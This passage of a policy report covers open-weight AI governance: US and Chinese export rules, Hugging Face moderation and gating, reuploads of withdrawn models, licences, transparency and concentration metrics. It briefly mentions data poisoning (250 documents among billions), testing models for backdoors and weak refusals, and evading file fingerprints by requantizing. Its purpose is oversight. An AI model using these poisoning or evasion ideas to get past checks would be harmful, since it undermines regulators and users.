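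Some lawmakers also want more American models. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Garbarino and Moolenaar asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), in The Star, reports that a bill Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. More American producers would make the market less concentrated, but there would also be more companies that could publish something unsafe.

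### China's rules on release

Beijing has more power over most of the weights people download, and in 2026 it cautiously began to use that power. In July officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The draft rules that followed on 16 October were much milder than the limits discussed in July.

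China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it to foreign users, and state the recipient, country and intended use.

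Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that the draft catalogue would restrict models that are above 10²⁶ training operations, above 2 trillion parameters or among the ten most capable in the world. The source is a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The rules would also ban the export of models trained on what China classifies as core data.

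Technology that is already public is exempt, and future open-source releases would get licences automatically, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3, with about 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the limit but exempt because it is already public. An open-source successor of the same size would need a licence but would get one automatically.

新华网 (2026), the state news agency's website, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that companies could essentially export as soon as they file. The rules would cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, but not access through an API or an app. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. The ministry justifies this partly as a way to keep AI under human control.

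DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, so the rules have not stopped releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that ordinary users are unlikely to lose access. But once a licensing system exists, officials could replace automatic approval with case-by-case decisions without a new law. That would be the quickest way for any government to cut the supply of new open-weight models, and it could serve safety or trade policy equally well.

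### What a single hub can enforce

Hugging Face can act on any model it hosts, whoever made it and wherever they live. Under its content policy, users can report a model, and staff can attach a warning, disable the page or ask the uploader to change the model. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. Removing a model also breaks any program that downloads it automatically, which can protect people who would not have noticed the problem.

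Uploaders can also gate a model, so that visitors must log in, share their contact details and accept the uploader's terms before downloading it. The uploader can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Meta gated Llama, but the gate does not carry over to copies. A conversion of Llama 3.2 that runs in a web browser accounted for 1.0 percent of all downloads of new models in Longpre and colleagues' data, and a browser program can fetch it without anyone filling in Meta's form.

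Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little withdrawing a model can achieve. Runway, which had published this image generator on Hugging Face in 2022, deleted its page there in August 2024. Other accounts uploaded the model again, and over the following year two of these copies were the second and fifth most downloaded new models on the hub, with 2.4 and 1.1 percent of downloads. Runway had made the decision alone, and Hugging Face allowed the copies. It could have deleted them too, but people would still have had their own copies.

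Speed matters more than thoroughness. Suppose that one downloader in a thousand would upload a removed model somewhere else. If the hub acts after 100 downloads, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody does:

0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.90

After 5,000 downloads, that chance is below 1 percent. Interest in a new model peaks almost immediately, so a hub that waits for complaints will usually act too late on a popular one.

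Strict rules on one hub can also lead users to move models to another. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, despite Hugging Face's rule on consent. Payment companies could influence Civitai because it sells services to its users, but they have less influence over volunteers who share files for free.

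A rule would work better if several hubs applied it together, particularly if they shared digital fingerprints of banned files. But each fingerprint identifies one exact file, so anyone could evade the check by quantizing the model again. ModelScope, Alibaba's hub in China, would also have to take part. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face adds another difficulty, because a company that produces models would then decide whether to remove its competitors' work.

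### Licences with conditions on use

A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence, as Google does for Gemma and Meta does for Llama. These terms formally apply to every derivative, including models far too small for any law to cover, but people who upload derivatives often replace the terms with a looser licence.

There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for breaking the use restrictions in an open-weight licence. The best-documented breach involved Meta's Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early version of the model. Meta replied that the work was unauthorised and that its policy prohibited military use, but it had no way to make the researchers stop.

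The legal basis for licences is also uncertain. A licence normally relies on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by a computer. If it doesn't, the licence terms would be a contract that binds only people who agreed to them, and someone who downloaded an ungated copy may never have done so.

Commercial conditions are easier to enforce than safety conditions. Moonshot can see which hosting companies offer Kimi K3 and ask them for a contract, and those companies have lawyers who read licences. A developer can't see a fraudster running its model at home, and the fraudster has already accepted a much greater legal risk than breaching a licence. Use restrictions therefore mostly affect companies that were unlikely to cause deliberate harm, though they can still discourage careless uses by those companies.

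Developers have been moving away from such conditions anyway, and the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences that many now choose do not restrict use.

### What overseers can see

Every threshold based on training compute depends on figures that the producer holds. The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate that compute. One multiplies the number of processors by their speed and running time, and the other uses the model's architecture and the number of training tokens. Outsiders can sometimes use the second method for an open-weight model because its architecture is public, but they still need the token count. If a company publishes neither its token count nor its processor use, its compute is hard to check.

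Training data has become harder to inspect. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent to about 39 percent. In 2025, for the first time, open-weight models that don't disclose their training data were downloaded more than models that Longpre and colleagues classed as truly open-source.

Part of this decline reflects a change in what people download. The small text models popular before late 2022 were often trained on well-known public datasets. The chatbots and image generators that replaced them need far more data, and their developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep it private. The decline therefore doesn't prove that individual developers became more secretive, but it still leaves regulators with less to check.

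The main legal safeguard is the EU's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data, which applies even to open-source models. The summary describes the kinds of sources used and names the largest. It would help copyright holders, or researchers looking for broad biases, but it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions.

### Monitoring concentration as competition authorities do

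Longpre and colleagues offer their public dashboard as a tool for overseeing concentration. American merger guidelines also use the HHI, and presume that a deal is harmful if it raises a market's HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

That test, applied to open-weight models, would have missed all three of Nvidia's actual and possible deals. Buying Reflection would add about 6 points to the index, using the market shares assumed earlier. Hugging Face distributes models but trains few, so buying it would barely change the index for producers. The Poolside agreement transfers engineers and a licence but leaves Poolside's share of downloads with Poolside.

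The largest change in the market was Qwen's rise to leading base model, which happened because developers preferred it. Competition law generally doesn't punish a company for making a popular product, and an authority that saw the index pass 1,800 points would have no deal to block.

The index would be more useful for deciding what to test. An agency could rank base models by the number of new derivatives they gain each quarter and examine the top few for backdoors and weak refusals. With this ranking, CAISI would have started with Qwen's small models. A second ranking, of repackagers, would identify the accounts whose files reach the most home users.

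Any such system needs a fixed definition of the market, because the HHI is about ten times as high for leading language models as for all new models on the hub. It also needs the cleaned download figures, which come from internal records that Nvidia would own after the purchase. The Justice Department could make continued access for independent researchers a condition of approving the deal.
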